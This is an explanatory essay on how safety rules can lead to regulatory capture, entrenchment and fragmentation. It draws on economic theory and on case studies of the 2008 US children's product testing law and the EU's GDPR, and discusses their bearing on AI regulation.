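# Regulatory capture and regulatory fragmentation: how safety rules affect competition and growth in AI and other fast-moving industries

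## What capture and fragmentation are, and how safety rules cause them

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or industry shapes rules, or their enforcement, to serve itself at the public's expense. Regulatory fragmentation occurs when several authorities regulate the same matter with overlapping or inconsistent rules. Critics of AI safety laws allege both. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect the companies that already lead it, and cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in American state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on the most capable AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Supporters of such laws suspect that the two complaints are a way to avoid regulation.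 The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), writes that AI companies have asked for their own regulator and for federal law to override state laws, and that both requests would free them from ordinary law. Some people partly agree with both sides. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated, but not on terms set by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

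### What counts as capture

The modern idea of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify the article with the idea.

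Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to compel, which companies lack. He expected any industry with enough political strength to seek control over entry rather than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share the money. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines at the time, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938.

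Stigler's example of truck regulation shows both capture and fragmentation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the limits differed. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and state regulation was one way they fought back. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's payload at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks threatened railroads less on long hauls) and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks do damage roads, and the figures cannot show how much of any one state's limit came from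 that concern. The Texas and Louisiana rule is harder to justify on those grounds, because a loaded truck does the same damage to a mile of road whether it serves one station or two.

Small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms typically had this disproportionate influence in industries with many firms.

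*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research since Stigler, distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one, which Dickinson quotes. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is regulated monopolies ending up in control of the agencies that should control them. The broad sense is too wide to work as an accusation, because it would include a patients' group that wins a warning label. The narrow sense leaves out the railroads, which were not monopolists of trucking and worked partly through statutes. The definition at the head of this section falls between the two, covering legislatures as well as agencies and requiring that the public lose.

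Large firms can also gain from a rule they never asked for. Entrenchment occurs when a rule strengthens the position of leading firms, whether or not they sought it. The firms it protects are called incumbents, meaning firms already established in the market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who revised Stigler's theory. American law makes drug companies prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. Both rules may still do more good than harm, because entrenchment is only about a rule's effect on competition.

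A rule that costs every firm 1% of its sales may raise prices and lead customers to buy less, but it leaves small firms no worse placed against large ones. Rules can also fail without any industry having planned it. American carmakers once had to fit catalytic converters that worked only with unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded. Some drivers used leaded petrol to save money, which ruined the converters, and their cars polluted more than they would have if carmakers had made a modest change to the engine instead. ProMarket, an online economics publication, reports the economist Andrei Shleifer's view that ideology, ignorance and the narrow missions of regulators can also produce harmful policies.

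### Why a firm might want a rule that costs it money

A company that supports a rule it will have to pay for may be acting out of conscience. It may also have done some arithmetic. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant firm gains from a cost that it bears itself. Their model has one large firm and a fringe of small rivals, who supply more as the price rises. Suppose a new product standard adds *m* to the rivals' cost of making one more unit and *c* to the large firm's average cost. The rivals cut their output and the price rises. If the large firm holds its own output steady, the model implies a price rise of

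*m* × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

where *s* measures how strongly the rivals' supply responds to price and *d* how strongly buyers' demand does. The large firm comes out ahead whenever that rise exceeds *c*. With *m* at $10, *c* at $2 and the two responses equal, the price goes up by $5 and the large firm earns $3 more on each unit. If buyers would walk away at the slightest increase, *d* is enormous and the gain disappears.

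The older worry in antitrust law was predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until a rival gives up. The firm loses money at once and profits only if the rival leaves, whereas raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. One way to raise those costs is a mandatory product standard, which Salop and Scheffman say may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator". In their analysis, a standard can also make the product more attractive, which increases demand and may leave buyers better off even at a higher price. Safety rules can have this effect, so a price rise alone does not settle whether a rule did harm.

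A fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm produces, does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it gives rivals no reason to cut production. But it raises their average cost, and if it is high enough, small firms close and others never start.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the best-known explanation of how a self-serving rule gets through a legislature. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had joined a White House price council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid the economists would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared the situation to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support such laws because they close their legal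 competitors. Baptists support them on moral grounds, which gives the laws their public justification.

In Yandle's theory, regulators have their own motives. They favor simple, uniform rules because these leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. His example is the requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have given equally clean air for much less money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude partly because finding a bootlegger in the coalition shows who profits from a rule but not whether the Baptists are right.

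### How much proof a charge of capture needs

Theories like these make capture easy to suspect, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, believe that scholars and commentators diagnose it far too readily. One of their examples is the American workplace safety agency's limit on cotton dust. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the limit once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they liked the barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or broad public support for this one would also explain the firms' silence. Stigler had encouraged inferences like Viscusi's by advising researchers to deduce a law's intended effects from its actual ones. But as the economist Roger Noll warned, every regulation moves money from some people to others,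 so researchers who look for winners will find some whether or not there was capture.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture has to define the public interest specifically enough for an opponent to refute the definition, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They also have to show that the industry intended the shift and pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, since the benefit may come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistake, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the closest to a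 proven American case, the evidence of industry action is too weak to meet this test.

That standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss some real capture. Firms seldom leave a record of wanting to harm the public. It therefore makes sense to treat entrenchment as a separate finding, which anyone can establish from market shares and costs without evidence of intent.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Capture can also be corrosive, which means that an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. They think firms find it easier to unite behind lighter rules for everyone than behind barriers that help some of them and hurt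 the rest.

Third Bit's blog essay *Regulatory Capture* uses the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, as the textbook example of capture because its staff took gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. Carpenter and Moss treat the same sort of conduct as grounds for suspicion rather than proof, granting only that capture "certainly seems plausible". The essay's concern about AI is likewise that companies will use their expertise to keep the rules weak, which is the opposite of the charge that they want strict rules to keep competitors out.

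### One fixed cost and ten jurisdictions

Fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with a firm's sales, such as paying a lawyer to read the statute, testing a design in a laboratory and writing a safety plan. A hypothetical rule with a fixed cost of $2 million a year would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 20% for a company with $10 million. Even if the rule is a very good one and treats both companies identically, it gives only the smaller company a reason to consider leaving the market.

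Legislators often exempt smaller companies or models from a rule by setting a threshold, such as a level of revenue or an amount of computing power used in training. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold meant to cover only today's most advanced AI models will soon cover a much broader range, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

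Now suppose that ten jurisdictions each adopt a rule that would cost $2 million to meet on its own. The total cost depends on whether the rules are identical, compatible or conflicting. A firm can meet identical rules with one product and one set of evidence. Compatible rules differ, but one product can satisfy them all, usually by meeting the strictest. For example, if one jurisdiction requires accident reports within fifteen days and another within three, a firm that always reports within three days obeys both. Rules conflict when no single product or practice can satisfy them all, as when one jurisdiction requires a firm to keep certain records for a year and another requires it to delete them after a month. The table assumes that under compatible rules each extra jurisdiction adds $100,000 for legal advice and paperwork.

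| Ten hypothetical rules | Fixed cost per year | Share of $10 billion revenue | Share of $10 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | $2 million | 0.02% | 20% |
| Compatible | $2.9 million | 0.029% | 29% |
| Conflicting | up to $20 million | up to 0.2% | up to 200% |

Only conflicting rules can multiply the full cost by ten, because only they stop a firm from reusing what it has already paid for. The first $2 million buys a design and the proof that the design is safe, and the firm can reuse both under identical or compatible rules. Under conflicting rules it may have to start again in each place, though $20 million is an upper limit, since ten versions of a product usually share some engineering. Ten authorities that each insist on a test in their own laboratory also belong in the bottom row, even if their safety requirements are identical, because no single test can satisfy them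 all.

The large company can absorb the worst case, but the small one would owe twice its revenue, so it would sell in one or two places and give up the rest of its market. Fragmentation can thus entrench incumbents even when no company has captured a regulator. When rules are compatible, the strictest jurisdiction in practice decides what customers everywhere else can buy. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether that jurisdiction got the rule right.

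### Why accidents multiply rules

An accident or a scandal puts the same problem before many legislatures at once. Dickinson traces a recurring sequence of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press to ChatGPT. Legislators facing frightened voters have little reason to wait for the neighbouring state. Each legislature also has its own committees and legal vocabulary, so their definitions may differ even when they agree on substance. For example, New Hampshire prohibits distributing deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) in order to embarrass, harass, defame or extort. Arizona prohibits unlabelled deepfakes of political candidates in the 90 days before an election. A publisher can comply with both laws but has to check for different things under each.

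Urgency can lead legislators to write more rules, and it can also open those rules to capture. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a consumer privacy act to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. In Dickinson's account, they relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders.

A single national authority does not guarantee coherent rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a federal government rushing to regulate advanced AI with quick fixes and by stretching laws written for other industries. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency. Dickinson would instead leave most new technology to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. This avoids hurried drafting because it needs no new statute, but lawsuits mostly compensate people after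 the harm, and American injury law varies from state to state.

Divided authority also has advantages. When nobody knows which rule will work, trying several at once lets people compare them. Ball makes this case for private overseers of AI. The government would license several, and developers could opt in to one in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The overseers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball adds safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which overseers win business by being lenient. The same argument and the same risk apply to states and countries. The argument is weaker for a product sold online everywhere, because the strictest state's rule may end up applying in every state, leaving no others to compare. A simpler advantage of separate legislatures is that one can protect people while the national government does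 nothing.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. A national law can set a floor, which lower governments may go beyond, or a ceiling, which they may not. For example, if a national law required accident reports within fifteen days, a state could still require them within three if the law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A floor keeps local protection and some of the fragmentation, possibly including direct conflicts between states' added rules, while a ceiling ends the variation on the matters it covers.

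The effect of a ceiling then depends on the national rule that remains. A strict one could spare a small firm nine of its ten sets of costs and still protect the public. If national law blocks state rules but sets none of its own, it protects nobody. Carpenter and Moss count preemption among the tools of corrosive capture. They give the example of two federal banking regulators whose rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s exempted national banks and federally chartered savings institutions from state mortgage laws. A ceiling also raises the stakes for lobbyists, because they have one national rule to influence instead of fifty state ones.

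To judge whether a safety rule has led to capture or fragmentation, one has to answer four questions. Who sought the rule, and did they act to turn it to their own advantage? Who bore the cost, both in total and relative to firm size? Can one product or practice meet the rules everywhere a firm wants to sell? How did safety, the entry of new firms and the industry's growth change afterwards?

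## Toys: the American testing law that followed the 2007 lead recalls

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys from American shops because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys, involved Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price, according to the September 2009 Claims Journal report *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test*. The most prominent recalls were of toys from China. The federal agency responsible, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), had shrunk from 978 staff in 1980 to 393. Consumer groups had asked Congress for years to strengthen it, but Mulock (2009) writes in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* that they made little progress until the recalls.

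Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The House passed it 424 to 1 and the Senate 89 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on August 14 (Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli, 2011, *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act*). A coalition of trade associations later said many industries had supported the law too, expecting an orderly introduction. By December 2008 the coalition was asking for a delay.

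The Act covers products meant for children 12 or younger. It capped lead in any part a child can reach at 600 parts per million from early 2009, 300 from that August and 100 from August 2011. It also cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It banned toys with more than 1,000 parts per million of certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and made ASTM International's voluntary toy standard mandatory. Makers and importers had to send samples to an accredited laboratory approved by the CPSC, issue a certificate based on the results, and put a tracking label on the product to make recalls easier.

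These rules were mostly national and came close to limiting how strict state toy rules could be. A state that wants a stricter rule has to ask CPSC for an exemption and show that its rule gives significantly more protection without unduly burdening trade between states. States could also keep toy rules they already had if they filed them within 90 days. Manufacturers had long wanted something similar. Mulock notes that they came to accept a federal product safety law in the early 1970s largely because state laws had become a confusing mix.

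### What one test costs per toy

A laboratory's fee for testing a toy depends on the design and the number of tests, and hardly at all on how many copies the maker sells. One importer told CPSC that tests on a hand-made German doll would cost at least $2,350. It expected to sell no more than 100 of each doll, so testing would add at least $23.50 to the cost of each one. This example comes from CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, a May 2021 staff review that the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted. In *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011), the rule that set out how often companies must test, CPSC also estimated an average of five hours of record-keeping for each product other than clothing and shoes, or about $182 at its rate of $36.43 an hour.

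The table applies both figures to a workshop that makes 200 copies of a toy in a year and a factory that makes 200,000.

| Cost of one design | Per toy, 200 made | Per toy, 200,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, $2,350 | $11.75 | 1.2 cents |
| Record-keeping, $182 | 91 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Total, $2,532 | $12.66 | 1.3 cents |

If the toy sells for $25, the workshop spends half the price on proving it is safe. The factory might need more tests, since under the 2011 rule companies should consider testing more often when they make a product in very large numbers. But even ten tests a year would cost it only about 12 cents a toy. CPSC staff treat a cost above 1% of revenue as potentially significant, and a company would have to sell 9,400 of these toys a year to bring the $2,350 down to 1% of its revenue from them.

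Many companies pay less than the doll importer would have, because CPSC lets them test a shared component, such as a paint, once and use the result for every toy that contains it. A small maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products told the agency that this had cut its estimated bill for each round of testing from $1 million to about $50,000. For a toy selling fewer than 100 copies a year, the cost fell from $2,000 to $200 or less. At $200, the workshop in the table would pay $1 a toy, still a thousand times what the factory would pay.

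Large companies spend much more in total. One large toy maker, with 1,700 products tested every year, told CPSC that it had hired six full-time employees just to manage the data. CPSC estimated the record-keeping cost for all children's products at about $197 million, but admitted that it had no proper survey to support the figure. It declined to weigh the rule's costs against its benefits, saying that the law did not require this and that Congress wanted no unnecessary delay.

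### Mattel's own laboratories

The Act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if CPSC accepted it as "firewalled", meaning protected from the parent company's influence. In 2009 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to accept seven Mattel laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California, the first to get that status. CPSC issued no press release. Two months before the vote, Mattel had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the ban on lead paint.

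A firewalled laboratory has to protect consumers at least as well as an independent one would. As CPSC explained when it approved a later group, the laboratory must also have procedures that shield its results from the manufacturer, report any attempt at interference to CPSC immediately, and let staff make confidential allegations. It needs the same international accreditation as an independent laboratory. (Whether a company can check its own safety is also an issue in the debate over independent audits of AI developers.)

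Some other companies also qualified. The later group included a laboratory owned by the packaging company MeadWestvaco, one owned by a Chinese printing company and two more of Mattel's, bringing the total to eleven, nine of them Mattel's. By September 2025 CPSC had accepted 702 laboratories, of which 37 were firewalled. But few small companies could afford to follow Mattel, which had run its own laboratories for about 25 years. Richard Wortman, a Los Angeles lawyer, told Apparel News that starting a laboratory was generally too expensive for the city's clothing makers (*CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*).

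Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, said the approval gave Mattel a competitive advantage and came close to letting the company police itself, but he accepted that an on-site laboratory might find and fix problems faster. Mattel said that having qualified people a few feet from the production line let it test more than any other toy company, and that it still sent some products to outside laboratories.

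There is good evidence that Mattel sought the firewall exception, but not that the exception amounted to capture. Claims Journal reported that Mattel pushed hard for the provision while Congress was considering the law, and that it spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, on all subjects. The standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss propose also requires a shift in policy away from the public interest, and evidence of that is lacking. The law requires a firewalled laboratory to provide equal or better protection, and no published figures show that Mattel's laboratories passed toys that others would have failed. Independent laboratories have had scandals too. In 2022 CPSC withdrew its approval from two of them after finding that one had issued false test reports and the other had fraudulently used a different laboratory's address and emblem.

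The case for entrenchment is stronger, because the exception is most useful to companies big enough to own a laboratory. Its value to Mattel is unclear, because Mattel has to pay for its laboratories and no market-share figures show that the company gained sales from the exception.

### Did small makers leave the market?

In a 2021 review, CPSC staff found no evidence that testing costs had driven out small companies disproportionately or increased market concentration. Census figures showed slightly fewer manufacturers in the relevant industries in 2017 than in 2008, but small businesses made up more than 98% of the makers of dolls, toys and games in both years. The number of businesses with no employees, typically home crafters and small importers, had grown. Imports of toys, dolls and games were worth $20.06 billion in 2009 and $20.13 billion in 2019, without adjusting for inflation.

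The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. "Small" here generally means up to 500 employees for a manufacturer, a category too broad to show what happened to workshops. The share of small firms can also barely change when many of them close. In an industry of 980 small firms and 20 large ones, the closure of 200 small firms would lower their share only from 98% to 97.5%. Concentration depends on how sales are divided among firms, which a count of firms doesn't measure. The growth in one-person businesses is better evidence that entry stayed possible, though online marketplaces were making entry easier at the same time.

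The anecdotal evidence is more negative. The doll importer blamed the law for the gradual disappearance of small-batch European toys from American shops and for the failure of businesses that sold them, but named no European company that had stopped exporting. Imports of dolls, toys and games from Germany rose from $55 million in 2011 to $69 million in 2019, although larger companies may account for the increase. Several crib suppliers said the testing rules had pushed makers of custom cribs out of the market. This could be true even though the total number of crib suppliers rose slightly over the decade, because standard cribs may have replaced unusual ones.

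Counting firms also misses the products that surviving firms drop. The wooden toy maker stayed in business but dropped many slow-selling designs because of testing costs, as one would expect when each design carries a fixed cost. It now mostly develops additions to its existing toys so that they can share tests. CPSC received only five comments for the 2021 review, and companies that had already closed were unlikely to write in. Some commenters welcomed the law because it had removed cheap, unsafe competitors.

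Part of the problem for European toy makers is fragmentation. CPSC staff considered accepting European or international test results but concluded that the methods differed too much for reliable comparison. Even an identical test would count only if it was done by a laboratory on CPSC's list, while the European Union lets makers verify many toys themselves. A toy may well meet both sets of rules, but its maker often has to pay twice to prove it. Some American retailers add to the duplication by insisting on particular laboratories. A commenter on the draft of the 2011 rule told CPSC that some retailers were making manufacturers use as many as four laboratories.

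### Delays, exemptions and the 2011 amendment

On January 30, 2009, CPSC suspended enforcement of many testing and certification requirements for a year, and it later extended some of the suspensions. It also exempted materials that rarely contain much lead, such as wood and most fabrics, from lead testing. But companies still had to obey the lead limits, and the Act had given state attorneys general the power to enforce it. Mulock points out that CPSC could not stop a state from suing during the suspension. The coalition of trade associations predicted that many retailers would be reluctant to sell products for fear of prosecution, since the Act's requirements still applied.

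The Act's wording caused some of the problems. CPSC's lawyers read the lead limits as applying to goods already made, including second-hand ones, which alarmed charity shops. Dealers removed about $100 million worth of children's motorcycles from their showrooms because parts such as battery terminals contained more lead than the Act allowed. CPSC said it could exempt a product only if a child using it would absorb no lead at all.

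Congress amended the Act in August 2011. The House voted 421 to 2, the Senate agreed unanimously the same day, and President Obama signed the bill two days before the 100-parts-per-million limit would have made existing stock illegal to sell. The amendment applied that limit only to new products, exempted ordinary books from third-party testing and told CPSC to look for cheaper ways to test. It also gave relief to "small batch" manufacturers, those with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products, for any product they had made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer in the previous year. The revenue limit rises with inflation and stood at $1,480,296 in 2026, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*.

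The relief changes how a small maker proves that its toy is safe, but the toy must still meet the same safety rules. CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* explains that a registered company can meet many requirements with its own tests or a supplier's written assurance. It must still use an outside laboratory for the rest, which include lead paint, small parts that could choke a child under three, pacifiers and cribs. The workshop making 200 toys would therefore avoid most outside testing on an unpainted wooden toy for a five-year-old, but a painted one for a toddler would still need laboratory tests for lead paint and small parts. About 2,300 businesses registered in 2019.

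A company just over the revenue limit gets no small-batch relief. If testing cost $2,350 per design, a toy maker with $1.6 million in revenue and 50 designs would spend about 7% of its revenue on testing. Importers qualify only if the foreign manufacturer is also under the limits, which is why the doll importer did not qualify. CPSC cannot change the definition because Congress wrote it into the statute. It could require less frequent testing, but staff recommended no change in 2021, partly because longer gaps between tests might let unsafe products through.

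### Lead after the law

Toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 12 in the 2019 fiscal year. Those figures cover all hazards, so they do not show how far lead recalls fell. The comparison also starts just after a scandal, when companies and officials were looking especially hard for problems. Mattel had no further lead recalls up to September 2009, but that is too short a time to prove much.

Better evidence on lead comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026) reports that the number of product samples violating the limits on toxic substances fell overall between fiscal years 2014 and 2024. Lead was still the most common violation, with 6,238 samples over the period. CPSC officials could not say definitively why the number fell. The cause might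 be better compliance, changes in staffing, or smaller shipments, which give inspectors fewer items to test. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal year 2024, and CPSC had staff at only 23 of 328 ports in August 2025.

A CPSC study in 2018 found that imports without a certificate were five times more likely to violate safety rules, including those on lead. This does not prove that testing made toys safer, because careful companies may be better at both paperwork and safety, but the link does help inspectors decide which shipments to open. From July 2026 CPSC required importers to file certificate data electronically, although GAO had found in January that the agency had no plan to ensure that they filed accurately and on time.

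GAO also found weaknesses in CPSC's supervision of laboratories. CPSC analysed past violations when it reviewed firewalled laboratories, but not when it reviewed independent or government-owned ones, which made up 95% of the total. It therefore has no regular comparison to show whether Mattel's laboratories are stricter or more lenient than independent ones. Outside tips had prompted 19 of CPSC's 21 investigations of laboratories since 2014.

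The Act required CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and lower them if that was technologically feasible. As of January 2026, it had never done such a review. Officials blamed a lack of resources, and GAO reported no sign of industry pressure, so this looks more like neglect than capture. CPSC agreed to carry out the review, but GAO still listed its recommendation to do so as open in May 2026.

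## Data protection and AI in the European Union: one law for many countries

Since 2018, a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has covered how companies in every EU country handle personal data. It replaced a 1995 directive that set goals but left each member state to write its own law, so companies had faced a different version in each country. Because the GDPR is a regulation, it applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. The EU passed it in April 2016 and gave companies until May 25, 2018 to prepare.

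The GDPR applies to any company that targets people in the EU, wherever it is based. Its definition of personal data includes the identifiers that let a website recognise a returning browser. Companies must collect no more data than they need, report breaches, and let people see, correct, delete or move their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

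Member states kept a few choices. For example, a child in Belgium can agree to an online service's use of personal data at 13, while in Germany a parent has to agree until the child is 16. A service can follow both rules by asking the parents of everyone under 16.

### Why websites kept their largest suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos and add social media buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor and often passes on an identifier. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used these contacts to track how websites responded to the GDPR. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, more than 27,000 distinct sites in all. Between May 23 and December 3, 2018, they opened each home page up to 14 times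 through a French connection, so that sites would treat them as EU visitors, and recorded every vendor the browser contacted.

One week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline. Concentration, a measure of how far a few vendors dominate, rose at the same time.

| Change since just before the deadline | After one week | End of 2018 |
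|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | back to earlier level |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | back to earlier level |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

A vendor in such a market can lose customers and still gain share. Suppose one large vendor has 800 contracts and a group of small vendors has 700 in total. If the large vendor loses 5% of its contracts and the small ones lose 25%, the large vendor's share rises from 53% to 59%, although it has 40 fewer contracts. Google and Facebook gained in this relative sense, and their services drove the increase in concentration.

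Google and Facebook did not have to lobby for this result. A website is responsible for what it does with its visitors' data, so each vendor it shares data with is a legal risk. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the large vendors because they offered a better product or seemed more likely to comply with the law. Concentration rose mostly among vendors that use personal data, as expected if legal risk was the reason. It rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites, not their visitors, made the choice. But the study cannot separate legal safety from quality, because the largest vendors may have had the advantage in both. Under either explanation the result is entrenchment, and these figures are not evidence of capture.

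The way the GDPR sets fines may have added to the effect. Sites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in revenue, of which €50 million comes from the EU, risks a fine of up to €40 million, or 80% of its EU revenue. It has good reason to be more cautious than a company whose entire revenue is €50 million from the EU, which risks a fine of at most €20 million.

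The figures for the first week are the most reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no proper control group, since sites outside the EU also had to obey the GDPR when they served people in the EU, and some changed how they treated all their users. They also had only one scan from before the deadline. Other research they cite found that vendor use had grown by 6% in the previous year, so it might have grown further in 2018 without the GDPR. In that case, vendor use was still lower in December than it would have been without the GDPR, even though it had returned to its old level.

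The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites kept contacting vendors before visitors had consented. If sites returned to their old suppliers because they no longer expected a fine, then much of the privacy gain disappeared along with the harm to competition. In advertising, the category regulators criticised most, both effects lasted at least until the end of the year. The GDPR also created some business for smaller firms, as the use of vendors that help sites comply with privacy law more than doubled.

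### Did the GDPR drive apps out of Google's store?

A study of mobile apps estimated much greater harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the GDPR reduced long-run app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third each. One benefit was that the remaining apps became less intrusive, according to a summary of the research in the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

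Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it then began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. A drop that sudden is more likely to come from a company deleting old apps than from thousands of developers leaving on the same day.

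Apple's store is a rough comparison, because its apps had to follow the same law. The number of apps there fell by about 8% before the GDPR, stayed level in the spring of 2018, and fell by about 10% over the following quarters. Neither drop was close to the loss of a third on Google Play. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it is surprising that a European law would have made so many apps unprofitable. Janßen and colleagues considered whether changes in Google's policy explained the departures, but thought the changes came too early or too late.

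The reply leaves the estimate of departures in serious doubt. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because deleting old apps does not stop anyone from launching new ones. The Oxford researchers suggest that stricter automatic checks kept out more copies and low-quality apps, and that changes to Google's search reduced some apps' downloads, but they have no figures for how much of the fall this explains. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The modelled loss of a third depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused the fall in entry.

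Johnson and colleagues cite other studies of growth, some of which found that the GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in EU technology firms and with less web traffic and revenue. Another found no effect on how internet networks connect to one another, though website vendors contribute only modestly to the traffic between networks.

### Thirty regulators for one law

National regulators enforce the GDPR, and they differ in resources and strictness. A company that operates in several countries deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country of its main establishment. The company therefore doesn't have to answer separately to every country, but it has a reason to put its headquarters where it expects lenient treatment. Google and Facebook both chose Ireland. Regulators in other affected countries can still open cases, and they keep considerable power over the result.

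In a 2020 survey by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, 21 of 30 regulators reported that they had too few staff, too little money or inadequate technology. In 2008 the European Commission asked 4,835 people responsible for data in companies and other organisations how strict their national regulator was. Those in Germany and Sweden rated theirs the strictest, and those in Bulgaria and Greece the most lenient. The 2008 survey measured reputation, and it came ten years before the GDPR took effect. But reputation matters when a small business decides how much to spend on a lawyer, and a German shop and a Greek one can reasonably interpret the same rules differently.

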